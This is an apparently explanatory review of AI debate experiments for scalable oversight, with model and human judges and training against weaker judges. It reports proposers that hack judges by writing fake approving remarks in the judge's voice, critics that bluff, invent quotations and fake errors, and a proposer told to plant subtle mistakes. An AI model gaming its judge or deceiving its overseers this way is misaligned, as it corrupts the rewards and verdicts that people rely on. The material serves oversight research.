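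Debate added 14 to 16 points in the first three pairings and had no detectable effect in the other two. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain in the third pairing fell to about 7 points, and Elasky and colleagues treat the lower figure as the safer estimate.

A commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that macro-F1 favours whichever method leads the judge to answer yes and no in more equal numbers. The researchers replied that plain accuracy also rose, by 8 to 11 points in the same three pairings. The gain therefore appears under both measures, though its size differs.

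### Fewer wrong solutions approved

Debate's gain over consultancy came mostly from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. With Gemini 3 Flash as judge, approvals of wrong solutions fell from 18.3% of all verdicts in consultancy to 8.3% in debate. The share fell from 27.7% to 18.5% with Opus 4.5, and from 16.0% to 8.7% with the larger Qwen judge. Judges rarely rejected right solutions in consultancy, and they did not do so more often in debate.

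This pattern is useful for training because a judge who rejects a correct solution withholds a reward the model should have received, while a judge who approves a wrong one reinforces whatever produced it.

Consultancy had nearly the opposite effect on the puzzles, because the proposer's explanations made both correct and incorrect solutions look better to the judge. When Opus 4.5 judged from the solution alone, it rejected correct solutions in 21.0% of all cases. When the proposer also explained its solution, these wrongful rejections fell to 2.5%, but approvals of incorrect solutions rose from 16.0% to 27.7%.

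The critic contributed more than extra text or computation. On the programming tasks, Elasky and colleagues added a second consultant, which solved the problem independently and defended its own solution. The larger Qwen judge did not improve significantly, and the smaller one got worse.

### The critic has to know something the judge doesn't

Models are often better at checking a solution than at producing one, but this advantage wasn't enough to make a critic useful in every pairing. The models here solved 60% to 74% of the problems and correctly classified 76% to 91% of the solutions. The advantage was present in all five pairings, including the two where debate failed, so it doesn't explain why those two differed from the other three.

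Elasky and colleagues propose a different comparison. Before any debate, the critic says whether the solution is right. The judge does the same after seeing only the problem and the solution. Debate can help if the critic is the better classifier. They compare the two by macro-F1, but the pattern also appears in plain accuracy, calculated here from the errors they report:

| Judge | Judge with the solution alone | Critic | Judge after the debate |
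|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76% | 91% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 63% | 78% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 78% | 89% | 88% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 83% | 80% | 83% |
| Qwen3-4B | 75% | 76% | 78% |

In the first three rows, the critic starts 11 to 15 points ahead of the judge, and the judge ends up about level with it. In the last two rows, the judge has little or nothing to gain from adopting the critic's view.

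A follow-up test on the third pairing supports this account. The researchers kept every debate unchanged but replaced the judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the critic. Debate's lead over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. The debate score hardly changed, while the consultancy score rose because the new judge could find more errors on its own. When the researchers also used the simpler prompt, the lead was 1.9 points, which could be due to chance.

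### Checking a criticism or taking it on trust

The second proposed condition is that the judge checks criticisms rather than summarising them. One programming task shows the difference. The program receives two numbers, *n* and *s*. It must build a tree with *n* points in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to *s*, or report that no such tree exists. A point's subtree consists of that point and everything below it.

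The proposer's program ruled out totals smaller than *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, which occurs when every other point hangs directly from the top one. With three points, the top subtree has size 3 and the other two have size 1, so the minimum is 5.

When the judge saw only the program, it checked the examples supplied with the task and one trivial case, then approved the program. In the debate, the critic argued that the lower limit was wrong. The judge worked out the limit for itself, then tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3. The program accepted this impossible request, so the judge rejected the program. The calculation was small, but the judge did it only when the critic had pointed to the lower limit.

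In another task, the critic correctly warned that a program failed when its input was 0, printing 4 instead of 1. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, drew up a table of checks in which the program printed 1 because of a special rule for 0 that the program didn't contain. The judge approved the program with 99% confidence.

To see how common each kind of behaviour was, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read samples of correct verdicts and record whether the judge had checked anything itself. The first three judges in the table had done so in at least 88% of these verdicts in both consultancy and debate. The rate fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate for gpt-oss-20B, and from 67% to 53% for Qwen3-4B. Adding a critic seems to have led these two judges to check less often. No person has yet checked Claude Opus's ratings, but a few misread transcripts could not easily explain the large drop for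 gpt-oss-20B.

A June update by Elasky and colleagues makes this condition look less secure. On the programming tasks, the larger Qwen judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. They concluded that the judge was probably "just rubber stamping" the critic to a large extent, even though it was prompted to verify everything for itself. Problems that fool the critic are probably harder for the judge too, which may explain some of the drop. The reviewer had credited this same judge with its own checks in 98% of its correct debate verdicts, but a judge can write out a check and still be led by the critic's conclusion.

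If the judge mostly copies the critic, an overseer could use the critic's verdict directly and get about the same accuracy. The judge is needed when the critic can't be trusted, and this experiment barely tests that case. The instructions described a collaborative review in which both participants win if the solution is right and the critic agrees. The commenter who questioned macro-F1 also said this sounded less like adversarial debate than "a scaffolded grader", meaning a grading model with extra steps. The researchers agreed that their debate was not adversarial and said they wanted to test both adversarial and collaborative debate under training.

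An honest critic can also be wrong. Elasky and colleagues found that critics objected to correct solutions in less than 2% of the puzzle cases, but in 3% to 11% of the programming cases. In one programming case, the critic traced a correct program by hand and skipped a line that lowered a counter. The proposer pointed out the omission, but the critic repeated the faulty trace. Such false objections are easier to make about code, where a wrong trace looks plausible to anyone who isn't running the program.

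### One criticism was enough

Elasky and colleagues also showed judges only the solution and the critic's first statement. In the three pairings where debate had helped, these verdicts matched those from the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases, and macro-F1 differed by no more than chance could explain. Kenton and colleagues had also found no significant difference between one round of debate and three.

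With Qwen3-4B as judge, the later speeches turned 104 rejections into approvals and 28 approvals into rejections, but the judge became no more accurate overall.

For labelling solutions, then, a single independent criticism gives the same benefit as a full debate at lower cost. With the two Opus models, the criticism cost about $0.76 per puzzle, compared with $1.55 for the debate. Rebuttals might still be worth having during training, which this experiment did not test.

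### Five pairings

Elasky and colleagues derived their two conditions from the same five pairings that the conditions are meant to explain. A measure unrelated to success would still have a one-in-ten chance of ranking the three successful pairings at the top, and the researchers considered several measures. Both unsuccessful pairings failed both conditions, so the data can't show whether a judge that checks carefully would benefit from a mediocre critic, or whether a judge that never checks would benefit from an excellent one. The successful pairings also included the most capable models, so general ability could explain much of the pattern.

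The June update added three pairings on olympiad maths problems, and counted two of them as further successes. The comparison with consultancy flatters debate here, as these macro-F1 scores show:

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Consultancy | Solution alone | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 53.5 | 64.1 | 69.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68.2 | 75.0 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

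Listening to a consultant made all three judges perform worse than reading the solution alone. For gpt-oss, debate only reversed that loss. Compared with reading the solution alone, debate improved results for one of the three maths pairings. On code and puzzles, it matters much less whether the baseline is the consultant or the solution alone, and the three original successes remain with either baseline.

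Scoring by final answers also caused a problem in maths. In pilot debates, the proposer sometimes reached the right number through an unjustified step. A critic should attack such a step, but the answer key counts the solution as correct, so a judge persuaded by the critic loses points.

Elasky and colleagues recommend an audit before anyone uses debate to label solutions. The auditor takes a small sample with known answers, measures whether the critic classifies it better than the judge, and reads some transcripts to see whether the judge checks the arguments. This is practical for code. They hope debate will eventually be useful for research proposals and experimental designs, but even a small sample of reliable labels may be hard to get for those tasks, and a critic that outperforms the judge on code may not do so on them.

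All the judges in these experiments were models, but *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots in which people who could not program judged debates about what a piece of code would output. The researchers dropped the project in that form, mainly because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus would not argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions.

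## Training a model by debate against a weaker judge

The judges in those experiments labelled solutions, but nobody trained a model on the labels. Debate began as a training method. Irving and colleagues chose self-play partly because a beginner faces another beginner, and the task gets harder for each side as the other improves. Arnesen and colleagues later trained debaters on stories that the judge couldn't read. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published results from training a far more capable model by debate on maths problems, with a weaker judge that could read each problem and solution in full.

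### One model in two roles

The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students. The researchers trained on half of them and tested on the other half. The debater was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged throughout. At first the debater solved slightly fewer problems than the judge, but soon it solved more.

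Each debate went like this:

1. The proposer reasons privately, then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The critic, which is the same model with a different prompt, reads the problem and the solution, reasons privately and writes a critique.
3. The judge reads everything except the private reasoning and decides whether the final answer is right. It does this eight times independently.
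4. The proposer's reward, *r*, is the share of the eight verdicts in its favour. The critic's reward is 1 − *r*.

If six of the eight verdicts favour the proposer, the proposer earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25. To train the model on a turn, the researchers kept the earlier turns fixed, had the model write several versions of that turn and compared their rewards. The critic therefore learned from comparisons between different critiques of the same solution.

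For comparison, they trained one version without a critic, which is ordinary RLAIF, and another with an answer key in place of the judge. The answer-key version gives a rough upper limit on what any judge could achieve. In the debates and in the runs without a critic, they used the correct answers only for measurement.

### Measuring the judge

A rising reward can mean that the solutions are improving or that the judge is getting worse. To tell these apart, Kenton and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with the answer key, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

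MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, and FN is the number it rejects. TN is the number of wrong solutions it rejects, and FP is the number it accepts. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right. The table shows an honest start and two ways in which training could spoil the judge:

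| | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Proposer's average reward | Judge's accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 0.72 | 84% | 0.61 |
| Proposer hacks the judge | 69 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 0.96 | 72% | 0.20 |
| Critic hacks the judge | 7 of 70 | 1 of 30 | 0.08 | 36% | 0.11 |

In the second row, the proposer's reward has risen by a third, although the proposer solves no more problems than before. The judge's accuracy of 72% looks tolerable only because most of the solutions are correct. The MCC shows that the judge can now barely tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

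### What the critic changed

Accuracy on the test problems peaked at 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with the answer key. Training with a weak judge instead of the answer key therefore cost 4.7 percentage points, and debate won back 2.1 of them:

(74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 ÷ 4.7 ≈ 45%

This is the "45% performance gap recovered" in the paper's summary, which makes a gain of two percentage points sound larger. The figure is also sensitive to the ceiling, which comes from a single training run. It would be 57% if that run had peaked one point lower and 37% if it had peaked one point higher. The researchers put the probability that debate really had the higher peak at 99.9%, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

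Without a critic, the reward kept rising after the peak while the MCC and the accuracy fell. With debate, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy stayed close to its peak. A developer without an answer key sees only the reward and can't tell when to stop training, so a method that stays near its peak is more useful to her than one that peaks slightly higher but soon collapses.

Slower learning may account for some of the delay. To keep debate training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate, which controls how far each update changes the model, to a quarter of its usual value. Also, only half of each batch trained the proposer. But slow learning alone doesn't explain well why the proposer's accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there.

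The win rate in self-play can stay steady while both players keep changing in step, so the researchers matched proposers and critics from slightly different stages of training. Proposers improved until about 40% of the way through training and critics until about 25%, with no clear sign that the two were cycling through the same strategies.

### Writing the judge's lines

Without a critic, the proposer learned to add comments to its solutions written as if by the judge or the absent critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. It also wrote in a very authoritative tone, relied on unproven shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem faulty. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

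In one problem, a boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile during the day, in order from 1 to 9, and the secretary types whichever letter is on top when there is time. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to count the orders in which the remaining letters could be typed after lunch. The proposer reasoned that each of letters 1 to 7 is either still on the pile or not, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possibilities, and it assumed that letter 9 always comes next. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or the boss may deliver it after the secretary has typed some or all of the other remaining letters. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, there are *k* + 2 orders rather than one, and the total is 704. After its calculation the proposer added many remarks such as "Bob can't find flaws" and "Judge: Good logic". The real judge repeated the argument and approved it.

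A trick like this works on any problem, but skill at one kind of maths problem may not help with another. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, the model hacked the judge sooner. They concluded that learning to convince a judge generalises more easily than learning to be right, so even a few problems where hacking works could widely affect a model's behaviour.

Under debate, the proposer didn't develop the same habits, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem faulty. In one problem late in training, it had to find the smallest possible product of two quantities that add up to 8. The proposer worked out a lower limit for one of them and calculated the product at that limit. The critic replied, in fewer than 100 words, that the quantity can never reach the limit, because an equation that must have three positive solutions has only one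 real solution there. The judge worked through the equation, agreed and rejected the answer.

### Critics that win by talking

In early runs the researchers didn't limit the length of critiques. The critiques grew much longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured wordy arguments. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless the rules restrain the players.

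They used a word limit as the restraint, trying 50, 100 and 150 words and deducting reward in proportion to any excess. Training was stable under all three limits. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive, using bold type and emphatic language, and sometimes dominated the debate, but the proposer's accuracy held up.

A short limit also rules out some good criticism, since a subtle error can take more than 150 words to explain. Choosing the limit involves checking whether a critic that wins nearly every debate is exposing errors or inventing them, and that check requires an answer key. Without one, a developer would have to tune the limit on other tasks and hope that it still worked on this one.

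Training overrode the critic's instructions. The standard prompt called it an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded anything. A critic prompted to argue against every solution ended up behaving exactly the same way. This happened because the reward favored objecting. If the critic concedes and all eight verdicts go to the proposer, it gets nothing, but if it objects and wins one of the eight verdicts, it gets 0.125, whether or not the objection is sound.

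So the critic learned to quibble about wording, such as whether a problem involved real or complex numbers. It also learned to point out steps that the proposer had skipped, and these objections were more convincing. The normal judge could often reject a false objection. When the critic claimed that a correct solution contradicted itself by ruling out one value of *x*, the judge tried that value, found that it didn't work and sided with the proposer.

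The critic could probably assess solutions better than it could help the judge assess them. In a separate test, the researchers kept the proposer fixed and trained the critic using the answer key. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that they were too hard to change.

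The rules of these debates may have added to the difficulty. Only the final answer counted, as in Elasky and colleagues' maths debates, so a judge that accepted a criticism of the reasoning might still have to solve the problem itself.

### A weaker judge and a right of reply

Elasky and colleagues found that a single criticism helped a judge as much as a full debate, but they didn't test this under training. Kenton and colleagues did, using a weakened judge. They switched off its reasoning and limited its written verdicts to fewer than fifty words, so that it was unlikely to solve the problems alone. The judge's reliability held up best when the proposer could reply to a critic, less well when the critic got no reply, and worst with no critic. The proposer's accuracy followed the same order.

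With the reply, training against the weakened judge reached nearly the same accuracy as training against the normal judge without a reply. In preliminary tests, adding a reply did not improve results with the normal judge, since that judge was already reliable without one.

The debates were less encouraging than the scores. The critic mostly bluffed when arguing before the weakened judge. It made up quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and it used bold type and capitals for emphasis. Its valid criticisms were almost all about copying errors. The judge could have checked the quotations against the solution, but the critic swayed it easily. When the proposer was allowed to reply, it also used capitals and made accusations against the critic, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics than it had without the reply. The researchers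 see this as tentative support for longer debates, and they admit that the behaviour both sides learned was not what they had hoped for.

### Debaters with instructions to mislead

In another test, the researchers told the proposer to solve each problem privately, plant a subtle error and present a convincing solution with a wrong answer. At first it obeyed clumsily, and one solution included "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". With training, its accuracy rose to about the same peak as under the normal prompt, whether or not there was a critic. The critic again helped the judge stay reliable.

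Kenton and colleagues think the proposer dropped the instruction because solving the problem was an easier way to win than deceiving the judge. With no critic and a weak judge, the proposer spent about a fifth of training unlearning the instruction, then started to hack the judge anyway.

The researchers also told the critic to mislead the weakened judge. The proposer still reached about the same peak accuracy, but training didn't stop the critic from inventing arithmetic errors, and the judge became less reliable.

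Training thus made the proposer ignore an instruction to be wrong and the critic ignore an instruction to be fair. Both ended up doing what the judge rewarded. The researchers describe the test as mild, since an instruction in a prompt is probably easier to train away than a harmful goal the model has already learned.

### Better solutions from a worse judge

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with training experiments that another team ran at about the same time. In those experiments too, a proposer and a critic argued over maths solutions before a weaker judge, and the proposer's accuracy rose. But the judge became much less reliable because the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, general terms. In a four-turn version, the critic first said the solution seemed correct, then attacked it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer answer, and the judge rejected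 more and more correct solutions.

Training with an unreliable judge can still improve a model's accuracy because it compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. Its verdicts are nearly useless as labels, but right solutions receive more reward on average, so the model learns to produce them. A developer who only wants a better proposer may get one, as long as the judge accepts right solutions more often than wrong ones.

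The critic also had the last word in the standard DeepMind debates, so the order of speaking doesn't explain why their judge fared better. The tight word limit might explain it, as might the choice of models and problems. The other team's debater, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, could already solve most of its problems, so the team restricted its reasoning to leave room for improvement. The DeepMind problems were hard enough to make this unnecessary. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered.

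### Whether the critic has to learn

A trained critic makes training slower and less stable, so Kenton and colleagues tried other ways to reduce hacking. Showing the judge two solutions at once and asking for the better one led to faster hacking. Making the proposer write short numbered steps, which should have been easier to check, lowered its peak accuracy and made hacking worse. Debates with a fixed critic were no better than having no critic. They concluded from these preliminary runs that the critic has to train alongside the proposer.

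*Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), by the research group Arcadia Alignment, suggests the opposite. The group imitated training by selecting among many outputs, without changing any model. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. This took over 50,000 model calls and cost about $500 per problem. A weaker model then estimated how likely each solution was to be right.

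Choosing the highest-scoring of *n* solutions optimizes the proposer's output for the judge's score, much as training does, and a larger *n* optimizes it more strongly. Suppose the judge gives a wrong solution 0.9 and a right one 0.8, so selection without a critic picks the wrong one. If the scores fall to 0.3 and 0.7 after the judge reads a critique of each, selection picks the right one. The critic's output can be optimized too, by using whichever of its *m* critiques lowers the score most.

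On programming problems, selection without a critic made the solutions more convincing but less often correct. Adding a critic reversed this, and adding a reply raised accuracy further. On grid puzzles, selection helped even without a critic. On formal proofs, adding a critic helped, but adding a reply made the proposer more convincing and less accurate. Longer solutions with more room to think did worse than debate on the programs and puzzles but better on the proofs.

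On all three kinds of task, there was no detectable difference in average usefulness between an ordinary critique and the most damaging of ten. A later analysis in the comments found that extra critiques help, but mainly because averaging over them gives a steadier score. Choosing the harshest critique added little, except on programs when the proposer could reply.

A critique can sharply lower the judge's score even when its calculation is wrong. In one example, a program used a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a network. A weak and a strong critique both tested the formula on a centre with two neighbours, where it gives 6. The weak critique also gave 6 as the true value and called the match accidental. The strong one gave 4, presented this as a counterexample, and lowered the judge's score from 0.59 to zero. The correct value is 5, because it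 takes one step to reach the first neighbour and four more on average to reach the other. The formula was wrong, but so was the strong critique's calculation. The judge had to answer in a single word and could not write out a check.

The disagreement about fixed critics may come from differences in how strongly the proposer was optimized. Picking the best of 20 solutions is a weak form of training, and it treats each problem separately, so it can't produce a habit that spreads across problems, as impersonating the judge did. Over a long training run, a proposer has time to learn what a fixed critic misses. Arcadia Alignment also used only 28 problems in its main test and acknowledges that it could have missed a small benefit from a better critic.

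### A good judge or a small gap

Hacking may depend on how much stronger the proposer is than its judge, or on the judge's ability alone. In the first case, judges must improve along with each new generation of models. In the second, judges can become safer as they improve, even if proposers improve too. Wang (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, using small models and grade-school maths, without a critic. Claude Opus 5.5 ran the experiments and wrote the paper under Wang's direction.

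The table shows the results of training a model with 0.5 billion parameters against seven judges. At the start, the model solved 33% of the test problems. The second column gives the chance that the judge, before training, scored a random right solution above a random wrong one. The third shows how much of its initial ability to reject wrong answers the judge later lost. For example, a judge that rejects 84% of wrong answers at first and 53% later has lost 31 of its 84 percentage points, or 37%.

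| Judge | Ranked right above wrong | Ability to reject lost | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1B | 76% | 99% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 74% | 98% | 9% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 76% | 83% | 11% |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 83% | 85% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 84% | 82% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 84% | 67% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 89% | 37% | 33% |

Better judges lost less, and within each family the larger judge did better. But size predicted losses poorly across families, since the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters lost from 37% to 85%. Even the best judge accepted some obvious mistakes. One accepted solution had the right counts for the pictures three people had drawn, 5, 8 and 28, but gave their sum as 31 instead of 41.

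No judge in the table clearly improved the model's accuracy. The judges don't fully explain this, because this small model also didn't improve detectably when Wang trained it on the correct answers. A model with 1.5 billion parameters gained about five points when trained on correct answers, but Wang could detect no gain when it was trained with any of the judges.

To test directly whether the size gap determined how soon a judge failed, Wang compared two pairings. In one, the judge was about six times the size of the model it judged, and in the other about five times. If the gap were the cause, the first judge should have lasted at least as long as the second, but it failed 3.5 times sooner. It was also the weaker judge, which favours judge quality as the explanation. With twelve pairings in all, however, Wang could not statistically separate the effect of judge quality from that of the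 size gap.

Nearly all of Wang's judges were also at least as large as the models they judged. The one smaller judge solved problems about as well as its model did, so the experiment barely tests the case scalable oversight is meant for, where the judge is weaker than the model. The DeepMind experiment does test that case, but it can't settle the question either, because switching off the judge's reasoning both made the judge worse and widened the gap.

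## Human judges who start with a wrong belief

The judges in the training experiments were models. A human judge would bring her own beliefs, some of them wrong. Belief bias is the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion fits what one already believes, whether or not the argument supports that conclusion. A debater can exploit this by telling the judge what she already believes.

Even a correct belief can mislead a judge. Suppose she believes that masks protect people from COVID-19, and two debaters dispute whether home-made cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical masks. Cloth masks do block fewer, but the debater who denies this can win by praising masks in general.

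Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 about judges who start with a wrong belief, but the experiments with story questions could not test this, because judges had no prior beliefs about invented details such as an alien ship.

### Claims about COVID-19

The claim about cloth masks comes from an experiment by Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They surveyed 650 Americans and chose 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views on COVID-19, and half were sceptics who thought the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work.

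The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific articles. A judge first said whether a claim was true and how sure she was. Then she questioned either two debaters or one consultant over three rounds and answered again. GPT-4o played all the advisers, and the consultant defended the wrong answer about half the time. The advisers could cite web pages, including some that contained misinformation, but the judge could not open them. Each method had 448 sessions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after:

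| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 56.0 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |

Mainstream judges were 15 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, and sceptics were 5 points more accurate, though the difference for sceptics was not statistically significant. The paper's summary describes these differences as improvements from debate, but debate itself raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups.

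Before the judges heard any argument, sceptics were also only 2 to 4 points less accurate than mainstream judges, so a wrong view of the pandemic in general only weakly predicted a wrong answer about a particular claim. That makes the experiment a weaker test of belief bias than the choice of judges suggests.

Judges gave up their first answers more readily than the idea of belief bias would suggest. When a consultant argued against a judge's first answer, the judge changed it in 60% of sessions. Too much deference led to more wrong answers than stubbornness did. By the paper's figures, wrong consultants talked judges out of a right answer in 71 sessions, while judges kept a wrong answer against a right consultant in 21.

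The most confident judges were more stubborn. Debate corrected 62% of the wrong answers that judges had given with less than 40% confidence, but 33% of those they had given with at least 70% confidence.

The comparison between the two methods is somewhat biased toward debate. Rahman and colleagues ran the consultancies first, then picked 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained themselves well. The debate judges were therefore a better group, and they had already practised. Their 7-point gain within each session is more reliable evidence than the 10-point lead over consultancy, though a less thoughtful group might have gained less.

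### From 41% to 58%

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) describes an experiment in which people's general beliefs had more to do with their answers. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten technical developments, such as supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and images of black holes. Each participant first said which of two general statements she believed, for example that people have built reliable supersonic aircraft or that they have not. She then chose which of two specific statements was true. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it funded research into such flights and concluded they weren't viable.

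The false specific statement always fitted the false general belief. People's general and specific answers matched 67% of the time.

Next, the participant read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of at most 100 words each, and chose again. Each person judged only one debate. In the consultancy condition, she questioned a single copy that argued for one of the statements. These are the percentages of correct answers:

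| Condition | People | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| Debate, then a question on a related subject | 89 | 50.6 | 58.4 |
| Debate, before a discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0 | 63.0 |
| Debate, before a discussion with two models | 105 | 50.5 | 54.3 |

The last two group sizes follow from the paper's percentages. The five conditions add up to 493 people, 14 fewer than the 507 the paper reports.

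The paper's main result is the 16-point gain in the second row, which was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. But the 92 people in that group started 10 points behind the consultancy group and below the 50% expected from random guessing. Afterwards, 53 of them (58%) were right, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 47% to 67%. Random guessing would give a result at least that far from 50% in about one experiment in six. The 9-point difference between the final scores for debate and consultancy was also not significant by itself.

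The gain can't come entirely from the tendency of a group that starts unusually low to rise when its members guess again, because people who were wrong before the debate changed their minds more often than people who were right. Of the 54 who were wrong, 19 (35%) switched to the right answer, while 4 of the 38 who were right (11%) switched to the wrong one. In consultancy, the two groups switched at similar rates, 41% of those who were wrong and 44% of those who were right.

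The participants in the last two rows read the same kind of debate and answered again before discussing it with anyone, so they can be pooled with the 92. Accuracy among the combined 324 people rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, which is clearly above chance. This suggests the benefit of debate is closer to 10 points than 16.

People who began with the wrong general belief improved most but remained wrong more often than right. Their accuracy rose from 20% to 44% in the main debate condition and did not pass 48% in any condition. Accuracy among people who began with the right general belief rose from 62% to 70%. Neither change was significant on its own.

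These figures are far below the 88% that human judges reached in the story debates of Khan and colleagues. One likely reason is that the judges had no verified quotations. In the first round of the debate about supersonic flight, one side said that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976. The other, writing at the same time, said, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." The researchers had asked participants not to look anything up, so a judge who had never heard of Concorde had only two conflicting assertions to judge by.

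Carro and colleagues also tested whether a correction carries over to related questions. After the debate about the ban, for instance, they asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Final accuracy on the related questions was 58.4%, close to that of people who answered the question they had read about. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit carried over, but with 89 people, the accuracy was not significantly above chance.

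### Beliefs written into a prompt

The "weaker AI models" in the paper's title were weaker than Claude Opus 4.5, but many knew the subject better than the human participants did. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the right statement 85% of the time without a debate and 79% with one, a drop that just missed statistical significance. With a debate, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while the small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72% to 48%.

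To imitate judges with wrong beliefs, Carro and colleagues wrote the beliefs into the models' instructions. They instructed each model to answer from the assigned point of view, but to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons. Debate pushed Claude Sonnet 4 further towards its assigned belief. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with the right belief and fell from 13% to 8% with the wrong one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with the wrong belief rose instead, from 4% to 20%. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the results may partly reflect how each model handles conflicting instructions.

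Rahman and colleagues found that GPT-4o judged debates with 78.5% accuracy when they gave it a human participant's background and beliefs, and 69.8% without them. The debater was also GPT-4o, so the judge was not the weaker model.

The 78.5% accuracy came from debates in which the debaters knew the judge's assigned beliefs and could adapt to them. When they didn't know, accuracy was 77.3%, so the knowledge gave dishonest debaters no visible advantage. But nobody had trained these debaters to win, and the judges were models role-playing their assigned beliefs. The main danger of belief bias is a debater that identifies a real person's mistaken belief and builds its case on it. In both experiments with people, the debaters knew nothing about the judge's beliefs, so neither tested this danger.

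### Trusting an AI that is usually right

A judge may also hold a belief about the AI itself. A judge who knows that a system usually answers hard questions correctly has a reason to accept its next answer before examining it. Automation bias is the tendency to assume a machine is right and pay too little attention to evidence that it is wrong. Confirmation bias is the broader tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs.

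In the Modulo Research-led study *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) looked for these effects in the experiment by Bowman and colleagues. In that experiment, people with a chatbot did better than either the people or the chatbot alone. On the exam questions, participants who talked to the model more were right less often, and those who didn't talk to it at all did best. Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants answered the questions they knew and otherwise accepted whatever the model said.

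A rough calculation shows how much this strategy could raise scores. Suppose a person knows 43% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest. Alone, she scores about 57%, as the participants did. If she instead adopts the model's answer wherever she would have guessed, and the model is right on 66% of those questions, she scores about 80% without assessing any arguments. The real participants scored 75%. On the story questions, where few people could have known the answer beforehand, the length of the conversation made no difference, so the strategy probably doesn't explain the results on those questions.

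A person who defers in this way scores well but provides no oversight. She catches the model's errors only on questions she could have answered herself, and there are fewer of those as the questions get harder.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own. In a preliminary one, 192 people answered hard questions with help from GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who could chat with it scored 69%, significantly worse than if they had copied its answers. Others first read the model's arguments for both options, a debate without replies, and scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score.

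For the main experiment, the researchers recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Participants read GPT-4's answer and could check it online. Half of them also received a list of questions from GPT-4 meant to help them test its answer. The list did not help overall. In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

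Unlike judges in most debate experiments, the freelancers had time and access to outside sources. But they had no opponent who would gain by finding the error. The study acknowledges that it therefore leaves open whether a full debate would have helped them.

### When the judge is wrong every time

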